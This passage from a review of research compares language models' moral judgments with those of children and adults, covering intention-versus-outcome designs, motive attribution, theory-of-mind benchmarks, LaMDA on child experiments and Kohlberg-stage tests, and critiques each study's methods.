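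The researchers asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain in a few sentences why each act was or was not wrong, and trained raters picked the best student answer for each. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same request, with a limit of 600 characters, and kept its first reply. A sample of US adults then read the two passages on each act side by side, without knowing that a computer had written any of them, and chose which was more intelligent, trustworthy, virtuous and so on. The abstract gives the sample as 299 people, the number who completed the survey. The methods section gives 286, the number analyzed after excluding 13 who failed attention or comprehension checks.

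Readers modestly preferred GPT-4's passages on most of these qualities. On a scale from −10 (GPT-4's passage preferred in all ten pairs) to +10 (the student's passage preferred in all ten), the median was −1.4. The preference was stronger for the moral transgressions (a median of −0.9 on a scale from −5 to +5) than for the conventional ones (−0.4). When the researchers revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, 80% of the participants identified it more than half of the time. Many mentioned its length and word choice.

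All these figures measure readers' preferences. They show that GPT-4 could write an explanation of a moral wrong that adults found at least as good as a student's best effort. That is a real achievement, but it could result from fluent prose as easily as from a grasp of the difference between robbery and bad manners. The stronger preference for GPT-4's explanations of moral acts is suggestive at most, because it depends equally on how well the students wrote about the conventional acts. Nobody asked GPT-4 whether it would be fine to eat with one's fingers if the restaurant allowed it, or whether the robbery would still be wrong in a country without a law against it. GPT-4 also gave only one reply per act, so we don't know how consistent its explanations were. The explanations could still replace one part of the interview, since a coder could sort all ten into Turiel's categories and check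 whether the five about moral acts mostly cite harm and rights and the five about conventional acts mostly cite custom.

Turiel and Haidt disagreed about whether people moralize only what they think is harmful, and one recent experiment has tested language models on this question. *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* reports how GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 judged taboo acts that hurt nobody. The models condemned the acts slightly less than people do and were less likely to favor intervening to prevent them. Their ratings of wrongness tracked how bothersome they rated an act, not how harmful, which is close to the pattern that Haidt, Koller and Dias found. But a model's rating of bother is also just text, so the result shows that the two kinds of answer are correlated, as they are in people, but not that any feeling produced them. Haidt's stories have also been in print since 1993, so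 they may have been in the models' training data.

In a second study, the experimenters let GPT-5 act on requests instead of only judging them. It consistently condemned the taboo acts, but often helped when a user directly asked it to make one possible. It refused every time the user stated a malicious purpose. GPT-5 distinguished malicious requests from merely offensive ones more sharply in its actions than in its judgments, and asking only for its judgments would not have revealed this.

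## Experiments on intention, accident and outcome

Stories about accidents and failed attempts vary the agent's intention and the outcome separately. Crossing good and bad intentions with good and bad outcomes gives four versions of one story, a layout psychologists call a 2×2 design. The Boston museum study used two of the four. In one, a boy aims a ball at the bin but breaks a mirror, and in the other, a boy aims at the mirror but misses. The remaining two versions would have a boy who aims at the bin and hits it, and one who aims at the mirror and breaks it.

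One hypothetical judge looks only at outcomes and another only at intentions. A third, mixed judge gives 5 points of blame for a bad intention and 2 for a bad outcome (the points are invented).

| Version of the story | Outcome-based judge | Intention-based judge | Mixed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the bin, ball lands in the bin | Not bad | Not bad | 0 |
| Aims at the bin, breaks the mirror (accidental harm) | Bad | Not bad | 2 |
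| Aims at the mirror, ball lands in the bin (attempted harm) | Not bad | Bad | 5 |
| Aims at the mirror, breaks it | Bad | Bad | 7 |

The outcome-based and intention-based judges disagree only about the accident and the failed attempt, so only these two versions can show which judge a model resembles. With ratings for all four versions, a researcher can recover the mixed judge's weights. The two versions with bad intentions average 6 points and the two with good intentions average 1, so the weight on intention is 5. The two with bad outcomes average 4.5 and the two with good outcomes average 2.5, so the weight on outcome is 2. Yes-or-no answers can hide the smaller weight. If the mixed judge says "bad" whenever the score is above 3, its answers are identical to the intention-based judge's.

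Wrongness and punishment need separate questions because intention and outcome may carry different weights in each. Suppose the mixed judge gives 3 points for a bad intention and 3 for a bad outcome when deciding on punishment. A researcher who averaged the blame and punishment scores would find weights of 4 for intention and 2.5 for outcome. A judge who used those weights for both questions would produce the same averages, but would not show the gap between naughtiness and punishment that the Boston study found.

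Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, found that people's ratings of blame and wrongness depended on what an agent knew and wanted, and also on the action's outcome. Researchers have compared models almost only with adults on this subject. A test of Google's LaMDA model about helping people who drop things by accident or on purpose drew on experiments with children, but the human ratings in the studies below all come from adults. Any comparison with children therefore has to rely on results from different stories and different questions.

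### Three early studies

Researchers began testing language models on such stories in earnest in 2023. The models they used are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but some of the problems the researchers found remain.

For *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected 206 stories from 24 cognitive science papers, and two experts marked which factors each story contained. The question is whether somebody caused an outcome in 144 stories, and whether an act was morally permissible in the other 62. Intention is varied indirectly, through whether the agent knew the relevant facts in some of the causal stories, and through whether a harm was a means to the agent's goal or a side effect in the moral ones. In one moral story, an explosives expert sees a teenager about to set off a charge by accident and can save a crowd only by dropping a cinderblock on the teenager's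 head. This was judged permissible by 72% of the 25 people who answered.

The team sorted the answers of people and models into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", where ambiguous meant within ten percentage points of an even split. GPT-4's answers fell into the same class as people's on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. People were split on 29 of the 62 moral stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47% on those 62. GPT-4 did better on the moral stories where people leaned clearly one way, scoring 0.74 on a measure of how well its answers separated permissible acts from impermissible ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

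Training on human feedback did not reliably bring models' judgments closer to people's. Between a version of GPT-3.5 without this training and one with it, agreement with people rose from 37.8% to 41.3% on the causal stories but fell from 32.3% to 20.2% on the moral ones. Nie and colleagues also estimated how much each factor shifted the answers and found that the effects were quite different for models and people, so a model can agree with people about many stories while responding to different features of them.

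In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 Chat, usually requesting 100 answers from each. One experiment used Joshua Knobe's story about a company chairman who approves a profitable new programme and says that he doesn't care at all what it does to the environment. In one version the programme harms the environment, and in the other it helps. The chairman is equally indifferent in both, yet 82% of people in Knobe's study said that he harmed the environment intentionally and 23% that he helped it intentionally. This complicates the 2×2 design, which treats intention and outcome as independent, because people judge what someone intended partly by the outcome.

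GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro showed this tendency more strongly than people did. All their valid answers called the harm intentional, and none called the help intentional. Llama 2 showed a smaller difference. The models' ratings of blame also varied less than people's. For the harmful version, rated on a scale from 0 to 6, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) was 1.32 for people and averaged 0.30 for the models.

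Two more of the eight experiments came from research by Kneer and Skoczeń on hindsight. Only the result of the agent's conduct differs between versions, as when two friends drive home equally drunk and one of them hits a pedestrian. Respondents rated how probable the bad result had been, how reckless and negligent the agent was, and how much blame and punishment the agent deserved. When each person read only one version, a bad result raised the ratings of probability, negligence, blame and punishment. The largest effect was d = 0.83, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, d ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Gemini Pro gave only 28 usable answers out of 100, too few to conclude much from.

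Part of this exaggeration comes from how d is calculated, because d grows when answers vary less, even if the averages don't change. The models' standard deviations averaged 0.88, compared with 1.62 for people. That difference alone would multiply d by about 1.8 and raise the human maximum from 0.83 to roughly 1.5. The models' highest values are far above that, so either their averages were also further apart, or nearly every run produced the same number on some questions.

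The other hindsight experiment showed both versions together. People then rated the two agents as almost equally reckless and negligent, but still gave more blame and punishment to the one whose conduct ended badly. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern, with no reliable difference in recklessness or negligence. On this test, GPT-4 separated how badly someone behaved from what should happen to them, as adults do. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, two models of the same period, did not, since outcome still had a large effect even on their negligence ratings.

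Reduced variance is a particular problem for comparisons with children because child studies mostly report proportions, such as the share of the Boston children who called the accidental harmer naughty. A model that gives the same answer in every run can only score 0% or 100%, so it cannot match the result from a group of children who disagree. Almeida and colleagues had already set GPT-4's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, above the default to get more varied answers.

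Reusing published stories also risks contamination. For *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 write new stories by filling in a template with a fixed causal structure. Each scenario came in eight versions, which varied whether the harm was a means to a good end or a side effect, whether the agent could have avoided it, and whether the agent did the harmful thing or let someone else do it. In one scenario, an architect called Noor renovates a park, temporarily depriving the neighbours of it. In the unavoidable version, a city mandate would have closed the park anyway.

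A hundred adults rated ten of these scenarios on how permissible the conduct was and whether the agent intended the harm. They rated harm as less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect, by 0.09 on the rating scale (95% interval 0.03 to 0.16), and less permissible when it was avoidable, by 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31). They also rated harm as more intentional when it was a means (by 0.19) or avoidable (by 0.33). GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same pattern on both questions. Whether the agent acted or did nothing made no clear difference to the ratings of either people or models.

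These effects are small, partly because Fränken and colleagues used only mild harms, having found in earlier work that severe harms obscure the effects of other factors. GPT-4 could not reliably keep means and side effects apart when writing the stories, so a person had to supervise that stage. The stories lay out every consequence in advance, so they test how people and models judge foreseen harm. They do not show how a model would judge a boy who breaks a mirror by accident.

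### Newer models on fault and intention

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap (2026)* suggests that a model can match people on one question about blame and differ from them on a closely related one. It compares how people and models judge patients with harmful habits in healthcare stories. People and models gave similar ratings of how responsible a patient was for the behaviour, and both lowered their ratings when the patient had stopped after the diagnosis. But the models, including those that reason before answering, were much less willing than people to say that the patient was at fault. An experimenter who asked only about responsibility would have missed this difference.

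Other new work combines questions about wrongness and punishment, which the child studies keep separate. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the model Qwen3 condemned acts more strongly when it rated them as more harmful, which agrees with findings on people. But the measure of condemnation covers both questions, so this result can't show whether outcomes affect one more than the other.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using the full 2×2 design. It has 46 tasks on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, want and intend, and one of them is about harmful intentions. In the sample item, a doctor asks Xiao Wang to add a fluid to a patient's infusion bottle. The fluid is either harmless saline or far too much insulin, and Xiao Wang reads a label that either calls it a regular supplement or warns of a fatal overdose. Xiao Wang harms the patient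 by accident if the label says "regular" but the fluid is insulin, and attempts a harm that never happens if the label warns of an overdose but the fluid is saline. The scenarios follow a 2007 experiment by Liane Young and colleagues.

The model has to choose, from four short descriptions, the one in which the intention and the outcome differ in harmfulness, and then the one in which they match. Human annotators agreed with each other on 93% of the 186 questions. Tong and colleagues report that this is one of the tasks on which the 22 models they tested did markedly worse than on others in the same category. The best models, such as GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, still scored above 80% on the benchmark as a whole.

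This task tests whether a model can tell the four cells of the design apart, which it must do before it can sensibly weigh intention against outcome. A model that finds the task difficult isn't necessarily judging by outcomes, because the questions never mention blame or punishment. The format may also have made the task harder than it looks. The models had to compare four variants of a story and immediately print a letter, without reasoning, whereas a child at the museum heard about one boy at a time.

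A second task in the same benchmark draws on a 2011 study of accidental transgressors by Melanie Killen and colleagues, and is closer to the mistakes in children's stories. Nick is cleaning an exhibition room and throws away a painting by James because he thinks it has been abandoned. Ella knows the painting is James's but says nothing, because she doesn't want his work to be more popular than hers. The model has to explain each character's conduct, and is again asked only about what they had in mind.

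### When the story leaves the motive open

Vignettes for children usually state the intention or make it obvious. Outside experiments, people often have to guess it. A model that weighs intentions exactly as adults do could still judge an act differently from them if it guesses a different intention.

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, examined this with a story about a whistleblower. A physician bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, two groups of adults (125 and 742 people) had rated Bauer's moral character and four possible motives: duty, a wish to help others, self-interest, and a wish to harm or humiliate someone. Wu and Dreher collected the same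 ratings from five models, with 200 answers per model for each version of the story.

Across the four versions, the models' average ratings of Bauer's character correlated with those of the smaller human group at 0.90 to 0.95. This is weak evidence that the models judged as people did, because a high correlation is easy to get with only four data points. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated the doctor who kept quiet and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08 on a six-point scale.

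The ratings of motives differed much more. The table shows how much the average rating changes when Bauer reports the fraud instead of keeping quiet, with the smaller human group for comparison.

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| Duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
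| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Wish to harm | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People thought better of a doctor who reported the fraud than of one who kept quiet, but they did not think he had a stronger wish to help others, and they suspected him of more ill will. All five models rated his wish to help as stronger, and three rated his ill will as slightly lower.

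Suspected ill will also carried less weight in the models' judgments than in people's. Among people, each extra point of suspected ill will was associated with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower. For most models, the change ranged from a drop of 0.07 to a rise of 0.01. Wu and Dreher treat these figures with some caution because the models' ratings bunched at the top of the scale, which can distort the estimates. Depending on the model, between 45% and 71% of answers gave the maximum rating on all three items about duty.

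Such charitable ratings might arise because the model represents ill will internally but leaves it out of the answer, perhaps because its training discouraged accusations, or because it represents very little ill will at all. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tried to distinguish these explanations by examining Gemma 4 12B, an instruction-tuned Google model whose internal activity outsiders can read. For each motive, they trained a probe, a simple formula that estimates from the numbers inside the model how strongly a text expresses that motive. The training texts described 70 everyday events in four versions each, identical except for the sentence saying why the person acted.

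Wu and Shi then read each probe just before Gemma gave its rating, and put the probe's reading and the rating on a common scale, where 1 is the level of texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level of texts that state an opposite motive. The results below are for the case in which Dr Bauer reported the fraud inside the hospital.

| Motive | Probe's reading inside the model | The model's rating |
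|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Wish to help others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |

Gemma's ratings for self-interest and ill will did not differ reliably from the internal readings, so there was no sign of a suspicion inside the model that was missing from its answers. Its ratings for duty and helpfulness were well above the readings, which suggests that the extra virtue arises when the model produces its answer, while the malice is already missing before that point. A probe of this type can overlook information stored in some other form, and Wu and Shi examined the internals of only one fairly small model. They could not settle whether the later training that turns a base model into an assistant causes the pattern, because the base model's ratings hardly varied.

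Gemma did not rate everyone more favorably than people did, since it rated the doctor who kept quiet lower on every motive, including the good ones. Four Claude models tested in October 2026, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, also rated the whistleblower higher than people did on concern for others and lower on self-interest and ill will, so this favorable pattern is not limited to old or small models.

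The same bias appeared without a list of motives. In a parallel story about an insurance company, people explaining the employee's conduct in their own words mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues in 8.5% to 16.3% of answers, depending on the version. Gemma mentioned one in 0% to 1%. After Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the figure rose to between 55% and 93%. Most children's vignettes are closer to the version with the grudge because they make the character's intention explicit or strongly imply it. A model could do well on them and still differ from people when a character's motives are unclear.

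### Child, adult or neither

Models do not fit either human pattern well. When a story spells out what the agent knew and wanted, GPT-4 gave answers close to those of adults, though often more extreme. Young children tend to punish by outcome but judge naughtiness more by intention. It is harder to tell whether models do this, because none of these studies asked a model to judge both naughtiness and punishment for an accident and a failed attempt.

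Models do not seem to acquire abilities in the order that children do. Tong and colleagues ordered several tasks by the age at which children master them, according to published studies. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task that children master late, about people who hide their feelings, but only 62% on one they master earlier, about what a character can know from what he or she has seen. It is therefore misleading to assign a model a mental age, and a model that makes a mistake typical of four-year-olds may make it for a different reason.

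One such failure looks strikingly like outcome-based judgment. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,147 two-sentence stories in which a character lacks an important piece of information. In one, a can of crisps contains mould, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and, after being told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Paying was reasonable because she couldn't see inside the can. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A later version of the study includes GPT-5.

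| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

A score far below 50% can't come from guessing. GPT-4o almost always recognised that the character did not know the hidden fact, but usually judged her as if she did. Its written reasoning sometimes shows how this happens. In one story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. When asked to think step by step about what the neighbour would do, GPT-4o reasoned about the danger of the snake and concluded that he would call animal control. It did not consider that he couldn't know the snake was there.

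When the prompt repeated the question about awareness and the model's answer to it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the question about reasonableness rose from 24.9% to 84.1%. GPT-4o improved only to 42.2%, and Llama 3.1 405B rose from 10.0% to 25.8%. When asked to reason step by step, all three models scored below 40%.

This recalls the children who judged mainly by intention after Nobes and his colleagues reminded them of it, and the five-year-olds in Göttingen who could take each step from belief to blame when prompted. But five-year-olds who understood that the boy with the boxed skunk had a false belief also gave him credit for meaning well. GPT-5 identified what the character didn't know in nearly every story and still misjudged her more often than not, so it seems to use a person's beliefs in judging them less reliably than those children did.

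The comparison is loose, because Mary harms nobody and judging whether an act is "reasonable" differs from judging whether it is "naughty". The wording may also mislead, as it did in the story of Kevin's puppy, because buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea in one obvious sense. But ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation, since Gu and colleagues found that people answered the three questions more consistently than the models did.

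## Batteries of child experiments and tests of moral stage

The studies of intention and outcome mostly compared models with adults. Other researchers have tried to place models between infancy and adulthood, either by giving one model a set of experiments designed for children or by scoring its reasoning on Kohlberg's scale of moral development.

### Twelve child experiments as text

Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, rewrote twelve well-known experiments on infants and young children as text and gave them to LaMDA, a Google chatbot model, to find out which of children's abilities a program could learn from language alone. LaMDA suited them because Google had fine-tuned it to some extent but had not trained it on human ratings. Such training might have removed the mistakes the researchers were looking for.

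The team reused, with small changes, the questions that the original experimenters had asked children aloud. They described the puppet shows that infants had watched, and asked LaMDA what it preferred when the original experiment had measured an infant's gaze. LaMDA cited published papers in its answers during pilot runs, so the team also changed names, objects and colours. Sally and Anne, the girls in a famous test of false belief, became Rose and Eliza. "Blicket", a nonsense word from Alison Gopnik's experiments on cause and effect, became "zerpda".

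LaMDA went through each experiment ten times. Two of the researchers and two outside coders scored every run from 0 to 5. A run got 0 if LaMDA gave an irrelevant answer or answered a control question wrong. Scores from 1 to 4 reflected a rising share of correct answers. A 5 meant every answer was correct, which the rubric treats as equal to a child's performance.

| Area | Experiments | Average score | Best result | Worst result |
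|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social and moral understanding | 2 | 4.33 | 5.0, preferring a helper to a hinderer | 3.62, helping someone past an obstacle |
| Perception | 4 | 2.91 | 4.2, spotting an irrational way of reaching a goal | 1.64, counting birds behind a curtain |
| Theory of mind | 3 | 2.86 | 3.74, the Sally and Anne test | 2.1, a variant with a trusted informant |
| Causal reasoning | 3 | 1.34 | 3.42, gear A turns gear B | 0.44, finding which objects work a machine |

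LaMDA sometimes failed badly on causal tasks. When asked which objects were zerpdas, it answered that the zerpda was a bright blue wig. It did fairly well on a machine in which one gear pushed another, but its score fell to 2.02 when the two gears had to push each other. Children in the original study accepted the unusual arrangement as readily as the common one. LaMDA also did better on the Sally and Anne test, which suits four- and five-year-olds, than on the bird-counting task, which comes from research with five-month-olds. Like the newer models that Tong and colleagues tested, it did not acquire abilities in the order that children do.

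The moral score comes from only two experiments. One is a choice between a helper and a hinderer, and the other, about helping people, has two conditions with scores of 4.28 and 3.62. Without the helper-hinderer question, the moral average would be 3.95, almost the same as LaMDA's 3.92 for knowing that a car still exists after it drives behind a curtain, and lower than its 4.2 for recognising irrational behaviour, which the team counted as perception. Causal reasoning would still score far lower, but moral understanding's lead over all the other areas depends heavily on that one question.

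### From a reach to a written question

The helper question goes back to an experiment that Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom published in 2007. Six- and ten-month-old infants watched a puppet try and fail to climb a steep hill. A helper bumped it up the hill, and in other scenes a hinderer bumped it down. An experimenter then offered the infants both characters, and most reached for the helper. Infants also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer.

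An infant who responds this way for a social reason has to see that the climber wants to reach the top, connect each push with that goal, and come to like one character more than the other. A written version supplies much of this interpretation in advance, because it has to name the actions, and words such as "help" and "block" already imply approval and disapproval. LaMDA was only asked which character it would rather engage with, and a program with no representation of goals could answer correctly from the words that usually appear near "help". A stricter version would describe only the movements: the square touches the circle from below, the circle goes up, and the circle stops at the top.

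Presenting the task as text also removes the details that infancy researchers argue about. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* pointed to conspicuous events in the original videos and argued that infants might simply like whichever character they had seen when the climber bounced. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) compared the bouncing with a social cue, the climber's gaze towards the top of the hill, and concluded that the gaze drove the preference. LaMDA could not have relied on the bouncing, which rules out one alternative explanation for its result. But it could not have used the gaze either, so its answer is not evidence about how infants do the task, if they can do it at all.

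That last point is now in serious doubt. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, reported a much larger attempt by ManyBabies, a network of infant laboratories that run the same study together. It included 567 infants aged five and a half to ten and a half months, from 37 laboratories. Among those who saw the climber, 49% chose the helper. In a control version, the characters pushed a lifeless object, and 56% of infants chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from an even split.

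The wider literature gives more support to the idea that infants prefer well-behaved characters. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited*, an updated meta-analysis, pools 181 results from 4,036 infants and toddlers, who saw characters help, comfort or share fairly, as well as push each other up or down hills. It estimates the preference for the well-behaved character at 64%, with a 95% interval from 61% to 68%. The analysis found no sign of publication bias, but larger studies found smaller effects, which suggests that 64% may be somewhat too high. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026), infants who watched puppet shows online looked more at a character that always returned a lost ball than at one that always took it away. The evidence for a preference was mixed when a character acted inconsistently once after four consistent acts, and there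 was no evidence of one when the inconsistent act came first.

All this undermines the benchmark more than it undermines LaMDA. LaMDA chose the helper every time, which counts as performing like a child under the rubric. But a group of infants who chose the helper 64% of the time would score only 3 on the same rubric, and the ManyBabies infants would fall on the border between 2 and 3. (Each infant usually chooses once, so this compares a group of infants with repeated runs of one model.) A model that responded like an infant would therefore score lower than LaMDA, and a perfect score shows agreement with what adults think a good child would say.

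The ManyBabies study tested only the hill scene, but Kosoy and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Hamlin and others as the source of their question. That paper mainly found that infants prefer characters who harm individuals unlike the infants themselves, so it offers little support for a general preference for helpers.

### Help that nobody needs

The other moral experiment in the battery comes from Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, who studied whether infants help adults with simple problems. Its control condition, in which a man throws a peg down on purpose, is essential because he probably wants the peg back only if he dropped it by accident. Children in the original study helped more when the drop was accidental.

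LaMDA often offered to help, but it sometimes did so even when the man had dropped the object deliberately. The deliberate drops are needed because a program that answered every story with "Can I get that for you?" would offer help after every accident, regardless of what the man wanted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model offers help in 9 of 10 accidents and 6 of 10 deliberate drops. The 9 measures its readiness to help, and the difference of 3 measures how much its offers depend on the man's intention, which is what the experiment tests. Dialogue systems may offer help in both conditions because their developers want them to be helpful.

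The published scores cannot be used to calculate how often LaMDA offered unwanted help. In the main text, Kosoy and colleagues present 4.28 and 3.62 as results from an experiment about accidental and deliberate drops, but in the appendix they label the same figures "Out of Reach" and "Physical Obstacle", two kinds of problem that an adult might need help with. They suggest that the core of moral understanding may be available through language, but offering unwanted help is an error about the intention behind an act, and understanding intention is a large part of moral understanding.

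### Kohlberg's stages

Kohlberg studied the reasons older children and adults give for their moral judgments. In his best-known story, a man called Heinz cannot afford a drug that could save his dying wife. An inventor in the town has the drug, and people are asked whether Heinz should steal it. Kohlberg sorted their justifications, rather than their yes or no answers, into six stages, grouped in pairs. The sample reasons below are invented.

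| Stage | Main concern | A reason to steal | A reason not to steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (preconventional) | Punishment | He'll get into trouble if he lets her die | He'll go to prison |
| 2 (preconventional) | Self-interest and fair exchange | She would do the same for him | He'd be risking more than he stands to gain |
| 3 (conventional) | Approval and relationships | A good husband would do it | His neighbours would think him a thief |
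| 4 (conventional) | Law, duty and social order | Marriage gives him a duty to care for her | Society can't work if people break the law when it suits them |
| 5 (postconventional) | Rights and fair agreements | A right to life comes before a right to property | The town agreed on its laws fairly, and he should get them changed the same way |
| 6 (postconventional) | Universal principles | Any human life matters more than profit | Other patients' lives count as much as his wife's |

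Kohlberg thought that people move through these stages in order and that many stop at the fourth. Turiel's work with preschoolers is evidence against his description of the lowest stage, since four-year-olds already think hitting is wrong for reasons beyond punishment. Other critics argue that the highest stages reflect the values of individualistic Western societies, that the theory is gender-biased, and that it neglects intuition and emotion.

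Interviewing people and coding their reasons takes a long time, so in the 1970s the psychologist James Rest devised the Defining Issues Test, which replaces the interview with a questionnaire. According to *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a respondent reads a dilemma, decides what the character should do, rates twelve considerations for importance, and ranks the four most important. Most of the considerations reflect a particular Kohlberg stage, but Rest included a few meaningless ones to catch respondents who aren't reading properly.

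The main result is the P-score, which measures how much weight the respondent gives to considerations from stages 5 and 6, the postconventional stages. A consideration from these stages earns 4 points if ranked first, 3 if second, 2 if third and 1 if fourth; other considerations earn none. Multiplying the total by ten gives a score out of 100. If someone ranks items 12, 7, 3 and 9 in that order, and only 12 and 3 are postconventional, the score is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. The respondent's decision about what the character should do does not affect the score.

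A respondent who answers at random averages a score of 33.3 when four of the twelve items are postconventional, because each choice has a one in three chance of earning its points. With three such items, the random average is 25. The maximum is then 90, because at least one of the four choices must be an item that isn't postconventional.

According to the surveys that Tanmay and colleagues cite, junior high school pupils score about 20, senior high school pupils about 30, college students and average adults 40 to 46, and graduate students 53 to 63. A score of 30 might therefore come from a senior high school pupil or from random answers. Junior high school pupils score below chance because they prefer other kinds of reason.

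### Models on the Defining Issues Test

Tanmay and colleagues gave seven models five of Rest's dilemmas and four new ones. In one of the new dilemmas, a teacher called Rajesh can rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood if he agrees to eat meat there in secret. The team presented each dilemma in 48 arrangements so that the order of the options would not determine the result.

GPT-3 averaged 29.84, close to the random average of 30.56 for these nine dilemmas, and it often chose the statements in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, whatever they were about. Its score is therefore weak evidence that it reasons like a high school pupil, even though it falls in that range on the human scale. GPT-4 averaged 55.68, within the range for graduate students, and the other models fell between the two. Every model did badly on two of Rest's own dilemmas, one about reporting an escaped prisoner who has led an exemplary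 life, and the other about hiring a minority candidate in a prejudiced community. GPT-4 also did poorly on Rajesh's case, so its average is a poor guide to how it would rank considerations in any single case. The researchers decided among themselves which stage each new consideration belonged to, and the human ranges come from surveys that did not include the new dilemmas.

Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave the second version of the test to four newer chatbots in August 2025. Each chatbot took the full five-dilemma test ten times. Besides the P-score, Han and Chua calculated how much weight the chatbots gave to personal interests (stages 2 and 3) and to maintaining norms (stage 4).

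| Chatbot | Personal interests | Maintaining norms | P-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 |
| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 |

The P-scores varied little from run to run, with standard deviations between 1.1 and 2.9. By the ranges for the older test, Claude 4.1 and ChatGPT 4o are near the middle of the scores for graduate students, while Claude 4 and ChatGPT 5 are at the top or just above it. Han and Chua tested no people, so their remark that the chatbots show developmental patterns parallel to those of humans has no direct support. The scores also do not show a clear pattern of development, since ChatGPT 5 scored higher than ChatGPT 4o but Claude 4.1 scored lower than Claude 4. Han and Chua also write that ChatGPT 5 scored significantly higher than the two Claude models on personal interests,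 but in their data its average was the lowest of the four.

In every row of the table, the three scores add up to exactly 100, which the researchers do not mention. If they calculated the scores in the usual way, as shares of all the points available, then meaningless items received no points, and no chatbot ever ranked one among its top four. A program that merely favored grand phrases should have ranked some of them that high. This evidence is only suggestive, because the scores would also add up to 100 if the researchers had dropped the meaningless items before calculating the shares.

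### When models write their own reasons

Ranking ready-made considerations is easier than thinking of them. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, write their own answers to six classic dilemmas. They used three prompts: a plain question, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned each of more than 600 answers to one of Kohlberg's stages.

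| Stage | Share of the models' answers | Rough share among people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 5% |

The models gave postconventional reasons in 86% of their answers, compared with about 20% for people. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged stage 5.17, and the highest average for any model was 6.00. Even asking the models to answer as a philosopher made no statistically reliable difference, probably because their answers to the plain question already averaged 5.20.

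The human column is less reliable than the models' column. Kasat and colleagues give round, approximate figures and attribute them to the general literature on moral development and to the Moral Machine experiment, an online study that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. That study recorded people's choices but did not sort anyone into Kohlberg's stages. The contrast between humans and models is large enough that it would remain even if the percentages were considerably wrong, but the exact size of the gap means little.

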